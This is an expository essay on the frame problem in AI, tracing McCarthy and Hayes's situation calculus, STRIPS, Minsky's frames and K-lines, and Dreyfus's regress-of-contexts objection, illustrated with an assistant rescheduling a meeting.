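# Minsky, the frame problem and assistants that must act on context

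## The problem McCarthy and Hayes named in 1969

The frame problem is a difficulty in artificial intelligence, and later in philosophy, about how a machine that knows many facts can tell which of them an action changes and which matter to the task. For example, a user might ask an assistant, here meaning an AI system that acts for its user through tools such as a calendar and an email account, to move Tuesday's budget meeting to Thursday. The assistant may have access to years of appointments, thousands of messages, a contact list and a large stock of general knowledge, nearly all of it irrelevant to the request. It needs to know whether the other people and the room are free on Thursday, and perhaps that the finance director sent a message last week asking for the figures by Wednesday. The user did not mention that message and nothing in the calendar points to it, but it makes the request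 a bad idea as it stands.

Suppose the meeting has moved to a different date. The agenda, the guest list, the user's telephone number and the other appointments that week have not changed, and a person would find it odd to hear anyone say so. But a program that reasons by strict logic has to be told what stays the same, and the frame problem began with that need.

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Patrick Hayes named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), in a section titled "The Frame Problem" that is barely more than a page long. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Marvin Minsky of MIT used "frame" for something else, a data structure that represents a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the details. The shared word makes it easy to credit Minsky with naming the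 problem. Students evidently still confuse the two meanings, since the University of Texas at Austin's course note *The Frame Problem* includes a reminder that the problem "has nothing to do with frames".

The phrase "frame problem" has come to cover two different questions. The logical frame problem is how to describe in logic what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves unchanged. The relevance problem is how a system with much knowledge finds what matters to the present situation without examining everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem*, most AI researchers use the phrase to mean the logical question, while many philosophers take it to mean something much closer to the relevance problem. Solving the logical frame problem would not solve the relevance problem. A program could have a perfect rule for what stays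 the same when a meeting moves and still overlook the finance director's message.

### A program that works out what to do

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the problem because they wanted a "reasoning program" that would store its goals and its beliefs about the world and its own progress as sentences in a formal logical language. The program would search for a course of action that it could prove would reach the goal, then carry it out. McCarthy had described an early version, the Advice Taker, in 1959.

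McCarthy and Hayes divided the work of building such a program into two parts. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the recorded facts. The heuristic part is to find that solution. To study the epistemological part separately, they imagined a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". A person gives it the steps of a proof, and the program checks them and acts if they prove that it should. The logical frame problem affects even this program, which does not have to find proofs itself, because if the recorded facts do not imply that a plan will work, there is no proof to give it.

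The notation they built for the purpose goes by the name of the situation calculus. It has three main ingredients:

- A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could write one down, so the program only ever has some facts about a situation.
- A *fluent* is a property whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a given place.
- The expression *result(p, σ, s)* stands for the situation that comes about when person *p* carries out action *σ*, starting from situation *s*.

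With these, laws about actions become ordinary statements of logic. For example, if a person in situation *s* is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when that person opens it with the key. To prove that a plan works, one chains such laws together, with each action starting from the situation that the previous one produced.

McCarthy and Hayes tried this on a plan with two steps. One person wants to talk to another, looks up the number in the telephone book and dials it. They wrote down seven premises. The first two are that the caller has a telephone book and that the other person's name is in it. The third is that anyone who has the book and looks up a listed name then knows the number. The fourth is that anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of someone who is at home will then be talking to that person. The fifth is that the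 other person is at home. The last two are that a particular object is a telephone and that the caller has it.

The seven premises do not prove that the conversation takes place, although a human reader would say they do. The caller dials in the situation after looking up the number, but the premises about the telephone and the person at home describe the situation before. Nothing in the premises rules out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone vanish or sends the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by rewriting the rule about looking up numbers so that it also asserted that the other person stays where they were and the caller keeps whatever the caller had. They admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc", and noted that with *n* actions and *m* fluents, one might have to write *mn* such conditions.

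McCarthy and Hayes named the problem after their first idea for solving it. The idea was to attach a number of fluents to a "frame", describe each action by listing the fluents it changes, and presume that all the others stay the same. Programming languages already worked this way. An instruction that sets one variable leaves the others unchanged without the programmer having to say so. McCarthy's draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) traces the word to the co-ordinate frames of geometry. McCarthy and Hayes took the idea no further in 1969, but they did notice one difficulty, which is that parts of a situation can change independently in some circumstances and depend on each other in others.

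### Painting and moving

A smaller example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, isolates the logic. An object A is red and stands in the house. Two rules describe what actions do:

1. After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
2. After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. The second rule implies that A is now in the garden. The first rule implies that A was blue after the painting, but neither rule covers how moving an object affects its colour. Both rules would still hold if the move had turned A green, so the program cannot conclude that A is still blue.

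The obvious remedy is to add statements about what the actions leave alone. McCarthy and Hayes's successors call these frame axioms, and this case has two:

3. If an object has a certain colour, it still has that colour after someone moves it.
4. If an object is in a certain place, it is still there after someone paints it.

The proof now succeeds. By the first rule A is blue after the painting, and by the third it is still blue after the move. The fourth statement isn't needed here, because the move determines where A is. It would be needed if the two actions came in the opposite order. Without it, we couldn't prove that an object carried to the garden and then painted was still in the garden.

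Two actions and two properties require only two extra statements, but the number grows quickly with more of each. If a program has 100 kinds of action and 500 properties, and each action changes three properties, describing the changes takes 300 rules. Each action leaves the other 497 properties alone, so describing what does not change takes 100 × 497 = 49,700 frame axioms, about 166 for every rule that describes a change. A programmer who then adds one more property has to go back through all 100 actions and write a new axiom for nearly every one.

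Once the axioms are written, the program must also reason with them. To describe the world fully at the end of a four-step plan, it has to make 1,988 inferences about what stayed the same and 12 about what changed. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds that people cannot reason this way. Somebody who lifts one block off another does not think about whether the lower block is still the same distance from the sun. McCarthy's 1986 draft makes a similar point about speech, noting that people leave such facts out when they describe an action to each other, and the listener still understands.

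Many frame axioms are also false. The axiom that moving an object does not change its colour fails if the object is moved into a pot of paint. In an example from Gryz, a robot lifts block B off block A so that it can put A on block C, and it must infer that the top of C is still clear. A frame axiom can provide this information, but the axiom is wrong if lifting B causes another block to land on C. So the 49,700 statements would be a burden to write and search, and many would also need exceptions.

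The right conclusion can still be reached in principle. For a small enough world, one can write out every axiom and the logic works perfectly. The objection is that the method takes a lot of work and is badly suited to the everyday world, where both lists are very long. One would like to write a single general statement that things stay as they were unless something changes them. Ordinary logic is poorly suited to expressing such a statement, for reasons that researchers studied through the 1980s.

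### What can go wrong, and what follows along

Frame axioms specify what an action leaves unchanged. Two related problems are identifying the conditions an action needs to work and accounting for effects that nobody wrote down.

The first is the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy and Hayes described it in 1969 without using the name. Under their rule, looking up a number and dialling it leads to a conversation. But the page might be missing from the book, somebody might have inked out the number, the telephone system might be out of order, or the person at the other end might suddenly fall ill. They listed seven mishaps like these. Adding a condition to the rule could exclude each one, but there would always be others. As a tentative remedy, they suggested rules about what *normally* happens, and warned that the idea might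 be useless in the form they gave it.

The problem had its name by the time McCarthy wrote *Circumscription* (1980), where the standard example is a rowboat. A person can use a rowboat to cross a river if the oars and rowlocks are present and unbroken and fit each other. If the rule includes every further qualification that comes to mind, it becomes almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy made the point with the old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. An imaginary solver proposes walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that nothing in it excludes one. If the bridge is ruled out, the solver suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the proper solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or a sea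 monster might swallow it.

McCarthy did not think a program could deal with bridges, helicopters and sea monsters by assigning them low probabilities. He argued that people settle on the ordinary reading of the puzzle before any of these possibilities occurs to them, so they have nothing yet to assign a probability to. This seems right as a description of how people read puzzles, and it already goes beyond the logical frame problem.

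The second neighbour is the ramification problem, which concerns indirect effects. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, defines these as effects that are missing from the description of an action but follow from general laws about how parts of the world depend on each other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot must update its record of where the cup is and should keep its record of where the teapot is. But if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has left the cupboard too, although the rule for moving cups contains nothing about spoons.

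The spoon shows why the presumption that nothing else changes is too strong. If the program presumes that moving the cup changes nothing else, it will still record the spoon as being in the cupboard. Without the presumption, it can no longer infer where the teapot is. Thielscher concludes that indirect effects require a suitably weakened version of the presumption, and most of the technical difficulty lies in deciding how to weaken it. The same problem arises with a calendar. When the budget meeting moves to Thursday, the room booking and the lunch order should move too, while the guest list should stay the same.

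Researchers disagreed about how these problems fit together. McCarthy's notes *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), written around a discussion with other researchers, contain the remark "The frame problem may be the left ear of the elephant", meaning that it may be part of a larger problem, probably the qualification problem. According to the same notes, Hayes thought the frame problem was separate and easier. McCarthy attributed this view to Hayes's belief that he had already solved it.

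### Boxes, robots and STRIPS

The problem soon became a practical one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where a team was building a mobile robot called Shakey. The first version planned its actions with a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs. Its designers found the approach elegant but extremely inefficient except in the most trivial situations, and they blamed the inefficiency mainly on the frame problem.

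Bertram Raphael, who wrote the project's final report for 1970, described the frame problem to other researchers that summer in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (Raphael, 1970). He defined it as the difficulty of creating and maintaining an appropriate "frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem. This description is broader than McCarthy and Hayes's. It covers both the axioms about what stays the same and the bookkeeping for all the hypothetical worlds a planner must track while it compares possible actions.

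Raphael reprinted the paper in that final report, *Research and Applications* (1970), and its main example shows how simple remedies fail. A robot is at position A, and one box is at position B with a second box on top of it. The robot can move from place to place and push the lower box. If its task is to be at C, the program can't assume that only the robot's position will change, because if the box is in the way, the robot may reach C by pushing the box there. Listing the facts that each action changes doesn't solve the problem either. As with the spoon in the cup, pushing the lower box also moves the upper one. If the program has worked out and stored the upper box's position, that stored fact is now false, but it isn't on the list of facts to update.

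Raphael also estimated how many facts a planner would have to store under the most straightforward method, which keeps a complete description of every world the planner considers. He assumed 1,000 facts about the world, six plausible actions at each point and a plan of four steps. This gives about 1,000 possible worlds and a million stored facts, which was impractical on the machines of the day. If each action changes three facts, storing only the changes reduces the total to about 3,000, but the program then needs extra machinery to work out which of the original facts still hold after a series of actions. Doing everything in logic instead would take what Raphael called a "prodigious set of axioms". He offered no solution and invited suggestions, but he insisted that the problem was to find a *practical* method. He compared it to choosing a winning move in chess, for which a straightforward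 procedure exists but is usually worthless.

Two of his colleagues had a practical method by October. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a planning program of the same name, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which was still under construction. The program represents the world as a set of logical sentences, and each action by its name, the preconditions that must hold before the robot can perform it, and its effects. The effects are given as two lists. The *delete list* holds the sentences that the action makes false or doubtful, and the *add list* holds those that it makes true. For a robot that goes from *a* to *y*, "the robot is at *a*" is on the delete list and "the robot is at *y*" is on the add list. To predict the outcome of an action, the program removes the sentences on the delete list from the current description, adds those on the add list, and leaves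 everything else unchanged.

No frame axioms are necessary. In the example with 100 actions and 500 properties, the two lists would need roughly 600 entries in all, one deletion and one addition for each change, instead of 49,700 axioms. McCarthy and Hayes had sketched essentially the same idea a year earlier when they proposed attaching fluents to a frame.

To get this saving, Nilsson and Fikes gave up updating the world description in logic and left it to a separate mechanism, as they openly stated. The theorem prover is still used within a single situation, to check whether an action's preconditions hold or whether the robot has reached its goal, but not to reason from one situation to the next. The presumption that unlisted facts stay true is therefore built into the way the program runs. Because it isn't among the statements the program reasons with, the program can't check it in a case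 where it fails. This was a sensible choice for a robot pushing boxes around a few rooms, but it didn't answer McCarthy and Hayes's question of how to state the matter in logic.

STRIPS also needed a way to handle facts that follow from other facts. For instance, the program might infer from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and store that inference. Once the robot pushes one of the boxes away, the program has to discard it. Nilsson and Fikes chose a small set of primitive relations, such as an object's location, and required the lists to track only those. Each derived sentence was stored with a record of the primitive sentences it depended on, and the program could use it only while all of them still held.

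This works as long as somebody can say which relations are primitive. McCarthy's 1980 notes call the STRIPS approach a "rather naive" solution and criticize it on this point. For blocks on a table, it is clear enough that *on* is primary and *above* is secondary, but McCarthy could find no such clear division in larger areas of everyday knowledge. In his example, Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston. Whether Pat's wife, car or clothes went too depends on whether Pat was moving house or taking a trip, and a delete list for the action "go" has no place for that information.

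## 1974: Minsky's frames and his case against logic

STRIPS kept logic for describing a situation and left the updating to a separate mechanism. In his 1974 memo, Minsky wanted to give up logic as the basis of AI altogether. He thought that most theories in AI and psychology worked with pieces of knowledge too small and disconnected to explain how quickly people understand ordinary situations. A program built on logic stores separate sentences and has to find and combine the right ones each time. When people hear that a child is going to a birthday party, they seem to think of the cake, the presents and the other guests all at once, without assembling them from separate facts. Minsky proposed that a machine should store these things together too.

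Minsky never uses the phrase "frame problem" in the memo. His frames are remembered frameworks, which he places in the tradition of the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's "schemas" and Thomas Kuhn's "paradigms". He may well have known the other use of the word, since he thanks Bertram Raphael, a former student who had written about the frame problem in 1970. He also takes up both of the questions now called the frame problem. He asks how a viewer's position can change "without recomputing everything", and near the end he calls selecting what is relevant "a key issue". He has a much more definite proposal about recomputing than about relevance.

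### What a frame contains

The top levels of a frame are fixed and represent whatever is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots, which the program fills with the details of the particular case. In a frame for an ordinary room, the top level is roughly the inside of a box, with a slot for each visible wall. A slot usually holds a smaller frame. The frame for a wall, for instance, has its own slots for windows, shelves and pictures.

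Each slot can set conditions that its filler must meet. A simple condition might require the filler to be a person or an object of sufficient value. Other conditions relate the fillers of several slots, such as requiring two walls to meet in the same corner.

Before the program has looked at anything, a slot normally holds a default assumption, which the program takes as true unless there is evidence against it. Minsky conjectured that people never store a frame with an empty slot. On hearing that John kicked the ball, most people imagine a ball of a particular size and colour, although the sentence mentions neither. The defaults are only loosely attached, so better information can displace them. In one of Minsky's examples, a fable describes a lamb drinking at a river. A listener who usually drinks wine should still picture the lamb drinking water, because the river is stronger evidence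 of what the lamb drinks than the listener's habits are.

Unlike an encyclopedia entry, a frame also includes information about how to use it, what is likely to happen next, and what to do if that doesn't happen. Minsky wanted facts kept close to the procedures for using them, and much of his objection to logic was that it separates the two.

### Fitting a frame to a situation

Matching begins with a guess. Someone about to open a door inside a house expects a room and not a landscape, and can often tell from the door what sort of room it will be. Minsky's program would likewise choose a frame on partial evidence. It would then go through roughly these steps:

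1. It checks whether the frame is suitable, using features it has recently noticed. Its current goals determine which slots and conditions have to agree with reality.
2. It looks for information to fill the slots that can't keep their defaults, and checks each candidate against the conditions on the slot.
3. If it learns of a change, such as a movement it is about to make, it switches to a related frame that represents the situation afterwards.

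Without the goals, the program would have to check everything. A person crossing a room to answer the telephone needs to know where the furniture is, but can rely on default assumptions about the pictures on the walls. Scott Fahlman, a student whose proposal Minsky included in the memo, added that the standard of proof should vary too. A glance is enough to confirm that a desk is still in its owner's office, but identifying something as a unicorn requires close inspection.

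Few matches are perfect, so Minsky gave a lot of attention to what happens when one fails. Sometimes the mismatch can be excused. A table with only three visible legs may have a chair in front of the fourth, and a chair that is much too small may be a toy. Otherwise, the program uses the mismatch to choose a replacement frame, an idea Minsky took from Patrick Winston's 1970 thesis. Each frame is linked to similar frames, and each link is labeled with the difference. Suppose the program expects a chair and finds four legs and a level surface but no back. The difference "too few backs" leads from the chair frame to the frames for a table and a bench. The program can carry the four legs over to the new frame instead of finding them again.

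### Walking around a cube

Minsky's clearest example of his proposal about recomputing is a cube with markings on its faces. An observer sees face A on the left and face B on the right. After the observer moves to the right, A is out of sight, B is on the left, and a new face, C, is on the right. A program that analysed the new view from scratch would lose its description of A, work out B again, and work out C.

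Minsky's scheme has a frame for each view, and the frames share slots. The program uses the fact that it moved right to assign its description of B to the left face of the second frame. It attaches A to an extra slot for a currently invisible face, so it only has to work out C. If the observer moves back, the program returns to the first frame without analysing the image again, and keeps C there in a slot for an invisible face.

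A program using the situation calculus would need a frame axiom to infer that B's markings hadn't changed after the move. STRIPS would keep the markings because they weren't on the delete list. In Minsky's scheme, the two frames point to the same stored description, so the program doesn't need to infer anything.

Minsky extended the method from changes of viewpoint to actions. He suggested that a pair of frames, one for before and one for after, could represent almost any event to a first approximation. The shared slots would hold whatever stays the same, but whoever builds the pair has to know already what that is. This is easy when someone walks around a cube, since walking doesn't alter its faces. If somebody repaints face A while it is out of sight, though, the program will keep using the old description. Minsky himself noted that a bare pair of frames also has no place for information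 about the change itself. This makes planning harder.

Even changes of viewpoint soon become complicated. Minsky saw "a serious bug" in the simplest rule for a room, which applies the same "move right" to the room and to everything on its walls. When someone walks forward close to the left wall, the objects on that wall shift a lot, the front wall comes closer, and the right wall shifts slightly the other way. Objects also start to hide one another. As with the spoon in the cup, a single action affects parts of the scene differently, and a simple updating rule misses some of the effects.

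### What the birthday party supplies

A dictionary might define a birthday party as a gathering to celebrate a birthday. Minsky's frame for an American child's party adds what children learn by going to one. The guests wear their best clothes, and each brings a gift-wrapped present that the host should like. There are balloons and games such as hide and seek, and the food is cake, ice cream, soda and hot dogs. Someone blows out the candles on the cake and makes a wish. A program given only the fact that Jane was going to Jack's party could therefore use the frame to answer a question about candles. The party also fits into a larger frame for the day, in which the party meal replaces lunch. Minsky remembered a child who was full after the party meal but still asked when lunch would be.

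Minsky then retells, in four short lines, a story from Eugene Charniak's 1972 thesis. Jane has an invitation to Jack's birthday party and wonders if he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most young readers understand that Jane wants to buy the kite as a present and has no money, although neither "present" nor "money" appears in the story.

To explain this, Minsky proposed that the slots of a frame are the questions that usually come up in the situation. An invitation to a party raises the questions of what to give, whether the host will like it, where to buy it, where to get the money, and what to wear. Jane's thought about the kite fits the question of whether the host will like the present, so the program can infer that the kite is the present. The piggy-bank frame lists ways to get money out, including shaking, which connects it to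 the question of where to get the money. Minsky believed people know specifically that a silent piggy bank is empty, but quite a few of the people he consulted thought they worked it out from a general principle about hard containers.

Such a frame does help with relevance. From everything the program knows about Jane, kites and money, it brings up a few matters that usually count. A frame for rescheduling meetings could do the same for the budget meeting. But it would give the assistant a reason to look for the finance director's message only if someone had thought to include the question of whether anyone needs something from the meeting before the new date. Minsky asked whether the world is regular enough for anyone to prepare these sets of questions in advance, and thought the answer was "mixed". People expect many of the questions that come up, but not all.

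### The case against logic

In an appendix to the memo, Minsky criticized what he called the "logistic" approach, meaning any system that completely separates statements of fact from general rules of inference. He thought that no such system, whatever its notation, had coped with a realistically large set of facts, and he expected that none would.

His first example, getting from home to the airport, came from McCarthy. The programmer gives the program a goal and axioms, such as that the car is in the garage, that people don't go outside undressed, and that to reach a place one should on the whole move towards it. The program then tries to prove that some series of actions ends at the airport. Minsky accepted that this works in simple cases, but he argued that in more realistic ones it is much harder than people generally believe to find axioms that are always correct. The words "on the whole"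 illustrate the difficulty, since the route to the airport may begin in the opposite direction.

Minsky argued, under the heading "Relevancy", that for each fact a program needs further facts about how to use it and when not to. A logical system can draw the conclusions that its axioms imply, but nobody can tell it which ones to draw. Suppose a program has an instruction not to cross the road if a car is coming. It can't wait for a proof that no car is coming, because there usually isn't one. In PLANNER, a programming language from MIT, a programmer could have the program try for a limited time to prove that a car *is* coming, and let it cross if the attempt failed. Minsky objected that pure logic has no way to treat the failure to find a proof as a reason for acting.

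Minsky argued that more knowledge makes it harder for a logic-based program to act. "Look right, look left" is a reasonable first rule for crossing a road. But once the program also has facts about speeds, blind driveways and racing cars that come round the corner, it can no longer prove in any practical way that crossing is safe. If it then learns from a physics book that intense fields bend light, it might also have to rule out an invisible car built by a mad scientist. Such a program would never cross the road. Minsky concluded that a machine has to be able to represent "usually", and eventually to weigh the risk of death against getting anything done.

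Under the heading "Monotonicity", Minsky explained why adding an axiom that invisible cars don't matter when crossing a road would not stop a program from reasoning about them. Each step of a proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, and adding an axiom removes none of those steps. If the program could already prove that there might be an invisible car, it still can, and now it can also prove that the possibility is irrelevant. Logicians call a logic monotonic if adding a statement never removes a conclusion. In such a logic, axioms about relevance add new conclusions but leave all the unwanted ones in place. The new conclusions would have an effect only if a separate procedure used them to stop the reasoning.

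This argument is correct about what follows from a set of axioms, but a program doesn't have to derive everything that follows. McCarthy and Hayes had separated the facts a program needs from the method it uses to search them, so a defender of logic could leave the facts alone and write a search method that never derives anything about invisible cars. Minsky granted that one can build some of this knowledge into the theorem prover, but he also wanted it stored with the program's other knowledge, where the program could examine and revise it. STRIPS likewise can't examine or revise the presumption built into it.

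A better search method wouldn't fully solve the road-crossing problem either. The conclusion that it is safe to cross must be withdrawn when a car appears, but monotonic logic doesn't allow new information to overturn a conclusion. This is the strongest point in Minsky's criticism, and from 1980 logicians developed non-monotonic logics to deal with it.

Minsky next complained that logic has no natural place for knowledge about how to control reasoning. His example was the plausible rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. A program that applies this rule without limit will conclude that everything is near everything else, whereas a person uses it a few times and stops. One could define several grades of nearness, but Minsky wanted to tell the program to stop after about three applications unless it had a good excuse to go on. He admitted that he had no solution, but objected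 that the commitment to logic had kept people from looking for one. Lawrence Birnbaum of Northwestern University took a similar view in *Rigor mortis* (1991). He credited the logicians with emphasizing the content of knowledge, but thought that the dream of describing it independently of its use had distracted them.

Minsky also expected the number of possible combinations of facts to overwhelm logical systems as they gained knowledge. He noted that AI programs often did well on hard puzzles when researchers gave them just enough information, but that this success seldom carried over to larger domains. The same caution applies to the birthday party frame, because it's easy to include a question about money when one already has Jane's story in mind.

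Finally, he argued that logicians cared too much about consistency. In standard logic a single contradiction implies every statement, so a program with two conflicting times for the same meeting could prove anything. People often hold contradictory beliefs and still get by. Minsky mentioned a famous mathematician who, when told that one more step in a proof would lead to a paradox, replied that he would not take that step. On this view, how a thinker deals with contradictions matters more than whether it has any. That seems right for any large body of everyday knowledge. But a program that tolerates contradictions still has to decide which conclusions to trust, and Minsky offered no method for that.

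### How to find the right frame

Early in the memo, under the heading "Apology!", Minsky warns that he often proposes structures without specifying the processes that will use them. He also admits that he writes as though it were obvious how to attach conditions and fillers to slots, when it is not.

The largest gap concerns retrieval. Minsky asked how to find a frame for a new situation, and thought a complete answer would require a scheme for organizing knowledge in general. He regarded finding the right memory as "no less a problem than solving any other kind of puzzle". Links between similar frames help a program correct a bad choice, but it needs a frame to start from. Sometimes the previous frame provides one, as when a person goes through a familiar door and knows which room comes next. In a story, key words can bring a frame to mind. Otherwise the program would have to fall back on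 basic associative memory, which Minsky expected to succeed by itself only in relatively simple situations.

Minsky considered whether the network of links would grow too large. Ten million frames make about 10<sup>14</sup> pairs, and each pair could have several kinds of difference. This didn't worry him much, because most frames are too unlike each other to need a link and nobody lives long enough to fill the network. He was more concerned that the link a person needed would often be missing, because they had never had occasion to compare those two frames. He modelled his remedy on roads. No house has a direct road to every other house, but local streets lead to towns and main routes connect the towns. Likewise, a few typical frames could serve as centres from which a program could reach the less common ones.

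Fahlman's proposal has a similar gap. He imagined packets of related facts and procedures that a program could switch on together. Activating a few appropriate packets would make only the relevant knowledge available, so the program wouldn't keep "tripping over unwanted knowledge". Most of the difficulty lies in determining which packets are appropriate.

With frames, a program recognizes a situation instead of picking out relevant facts one at a time. This helps when the situation is familiar and easy to identify, as with an invitation to a birthday party. It helps less when a request looks routine but its importance depends on something unusual, such as the finance director's message. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a machine couldn't recognize the situation without already knowing which features were relevant.

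### Hayes's reply

Patrick Hayes answered for the logicians in *The Logic of Frames* (1979). He argued that most of what frames express is a new notation for parts of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". A frame corresponds to a property, such as being a birthday party, and a slot corresponds to a relation, such as the one between a party and its host. For example, the requirement that every party has a host who is a person becomes

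∀x (Party(x) → ∃y (Host(x, y) ∧ Person(y))).

In words, every party *x* has a host *y* who is a person. Putting Jack into the slot amounts to stating that Jack is the host of this party.

Defaults are harder to translate into logic. The default for a birthday cake is that it has candles *unless the program has information to the contrary*, which is partly a statement about what the program knows. A statement that every birthday cake has candles would be false, and the frame doesn't imply it. Hayes recognized that defaults gave the most trouble and suggested treating them as cases where a system reasons about its own knowledge.

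Hayes's translation of frames into logic is a convincing reply about what frames can express. It doesn't settle how a program should find the facts it needs, and Minsky had introduced frames largely to explain the speed of thought. Suppose one program has a party frame, and another has the same facts as separate sentences among millions of others. Once the first program has identified the party, the related facts are already together, while the second has to search for them. Hayes distinguished between what a notation means and how a machine stores and uses it, and he allowed that frames might contribute something to storage and use.

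A later proposal brought some of Minsky's organization into logic. In *Towards a Theory of Access-Limited Logic for Knowledge Representation* (1989), Crawford and Kuipers described a logic in which a program can reach only the stored statements connected to what it is already considering, much as one follows links in a network. This limits the search, but someone still has to create the right links.

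### Remembering what helped, and what to avoid

Minsky returned to the question of selection in *K-Lines* (1979), where he proposed that remembering an idea means partly restoring the state of mind in which one had it. On this theory, a mind consists of many simple processes called agents. When some of them solve a problem, the mind forms a "K-line", a connection to the agents that were active at the time. Activating the K-line later switches those agents on again.

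The section *K-Lines* in Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) illustrates this with an image from Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT. Before repairing a bicycle, you smear your hands with red paint. Every tool you use gets red marks, and the next time you repair a bicycle you can start by taking out the red tools. Nobody has to define in advance which tools are relevant, because the marks show which ones were useful. But you still have to recognize that the new job is enough like the old one. If it only looks similar, you will take out the wrong tools.

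*The Society of Mind* develops these ideas into a general theory. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the theory's roots to frames with attached procedures and to a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert built in the late 1960s. The robot had to look at structures made of children's blocks and build copies of them. No single method could reliably recognize even the shape of a block, and the robot also needed knowledge of which objects it was likely to see. This experience helped persuade Minsky that intelligence depends on many specialized processes and on ways of managing them.

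Some of these processes hold what Minsky called "negative expertise", or knowledge of what not to do. "Suppressors" stop an unproductive or dangerous action, while "censors" act earlier and stop the line of thought that usually leads to one. A pedestrian with a suitable censor wouldn't need to prove that invisible cars are irrelevant, because the censor would stop that line of thought first. Minsky suggested that negative expertise might make up most of what people know, and that it is easy to overlook because it isn't directly visible in what they do. The proposal addresses his complaint that axioms can only add conclusions, but it remained largely untested. Singh reported in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of the theory, partly because Minsky had presented it in fragments and at several levels of detail.

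## 1964 to 1992: Dreyfus's objection and the case for skill

Minsky's censors, like his frames, help only if the machine can recognize what sort of situation it is in. A censor that keeps an assistant from reading old messages whenever it moves a meeting would usually save time, but it would do harm in a week when the finance director has written. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, doubted that a program built from facts and rules could ever recognize such exceptions. He first argued this in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, and developed the argument in a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972).

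### The racehorse and the regress

Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age and past results, the jockey and the competition. Dreyfus granted that a program with the same facts might do better than the average bettor. But the result sometimes depends on something else. The horse might have an allergy to goldenrod, for example, or the jockey and the owner might have quarrelled shortly before the race. In a later retelling, the University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), the jockey has the allergy and the goldenrod grows at the track.

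One could give the program knowledge about veterinary medicine and about how people behave after a quarrel, but it would then have to find the useful items. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quotes at length, imagined that the jockey's mother had died the day before. People often do less than their best after a death in the family, but whoever recorded that fact would hardly have labelled it "horse racing". If the program instead collects everything it knows about jockeys, men and horses, it will bring up facts about centaurs. It could test each fact for an effect on the race, but then it would also have to test the fact that the jockey's second cousin has been elected dogcatcher in another city. The tests would never end, and if the program skipped some to save time, it might skip the one that matters.

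Dreyfus thought that people avoid this search because they already understand the situation they are in. He began with an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story then says "the box was in the pen". Readers take the pen to be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Minsky proposed giving the program enough everyday geometry to work this out. Dreyfus replied that the geometry settles the meaning only in an ordinary setting. If someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be inside a fountain pen.

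His argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Facts matter, and have a definite significance, only in a context.
2. To pick out the facts that matter, a program must therefore recognize the context.
3. A program can recognize a context only by its features.
4. Every situation has indefinitely many features, and which of them count depends on a wider context.

The program therefore has to recognize the wider context first, and a still wider one before that, which creates a regress of contexts. Writing rules for relevance doesn't help, because the program then needs further rules to determine when those apply.

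A simple line drawing of a face shows why premise 4 is plausible. A short curved line is a mouth if it lies below a nose and two eyes. By itself, it could be a boat or a hill. But the drawing is a face only because it has a mouth, a nose and eyes, so the program seems to require the whole before it can identify the parts. Dreyfus gave the larger example of recognizing a conspiracy. An observer looks at what people are wearing and doing, and ignores the number of insects in the room and the shape of the clouds at noon. The observer knows to do this because they already know that people are meeting and talking. Recognizing this requires distinguishing meeting and talking from other human activities, such as working alone.

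Dreyfus considered two ways the regress might stop. A program could start with features that have the same significance in every context, but nobody had found any. Or it could start with the widest context and work down, as Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT proposed for a conversational program. But the widest context is human life as a whole, and Dreyfus could think of no list of facts that would let a machine recognize it.

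The remaining possibility was that each situation grows out of the last. People carry over expectations about what is worth noticing, so they seldom have to identify a situation from scratch. Dreyfus found this plausible for human beings, but it leaves open how they recognize the first situation. Babies seem to respond from birth to a few things that matter for survival, such as nipples and smiles. Dreyfus allowed that building in reflexes like these and letting the computer learn "might be a way out", though nobody in AI was then trying it and he couldn't see how fixed responses would turn into flexible ones. This concession implies that the regress threatens a machine that starts with adult knowledge much more than one that learns.

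### A frame to pick the frame

Dreyfus made his argument in 1972, two years before Minsky proposed frames in his memo. He applied it to frames in an introduction to the 1979 edition, which he reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992). He called frames a step forward, because a program with frames approaches a situation with expectations instead of passively receiving facts. But the program can use a birthday-party frame to determine what matters only after it has recognized that the situation is a birthday party. If it uses another frame to recognize the party, it needs a way to choose that frame too.

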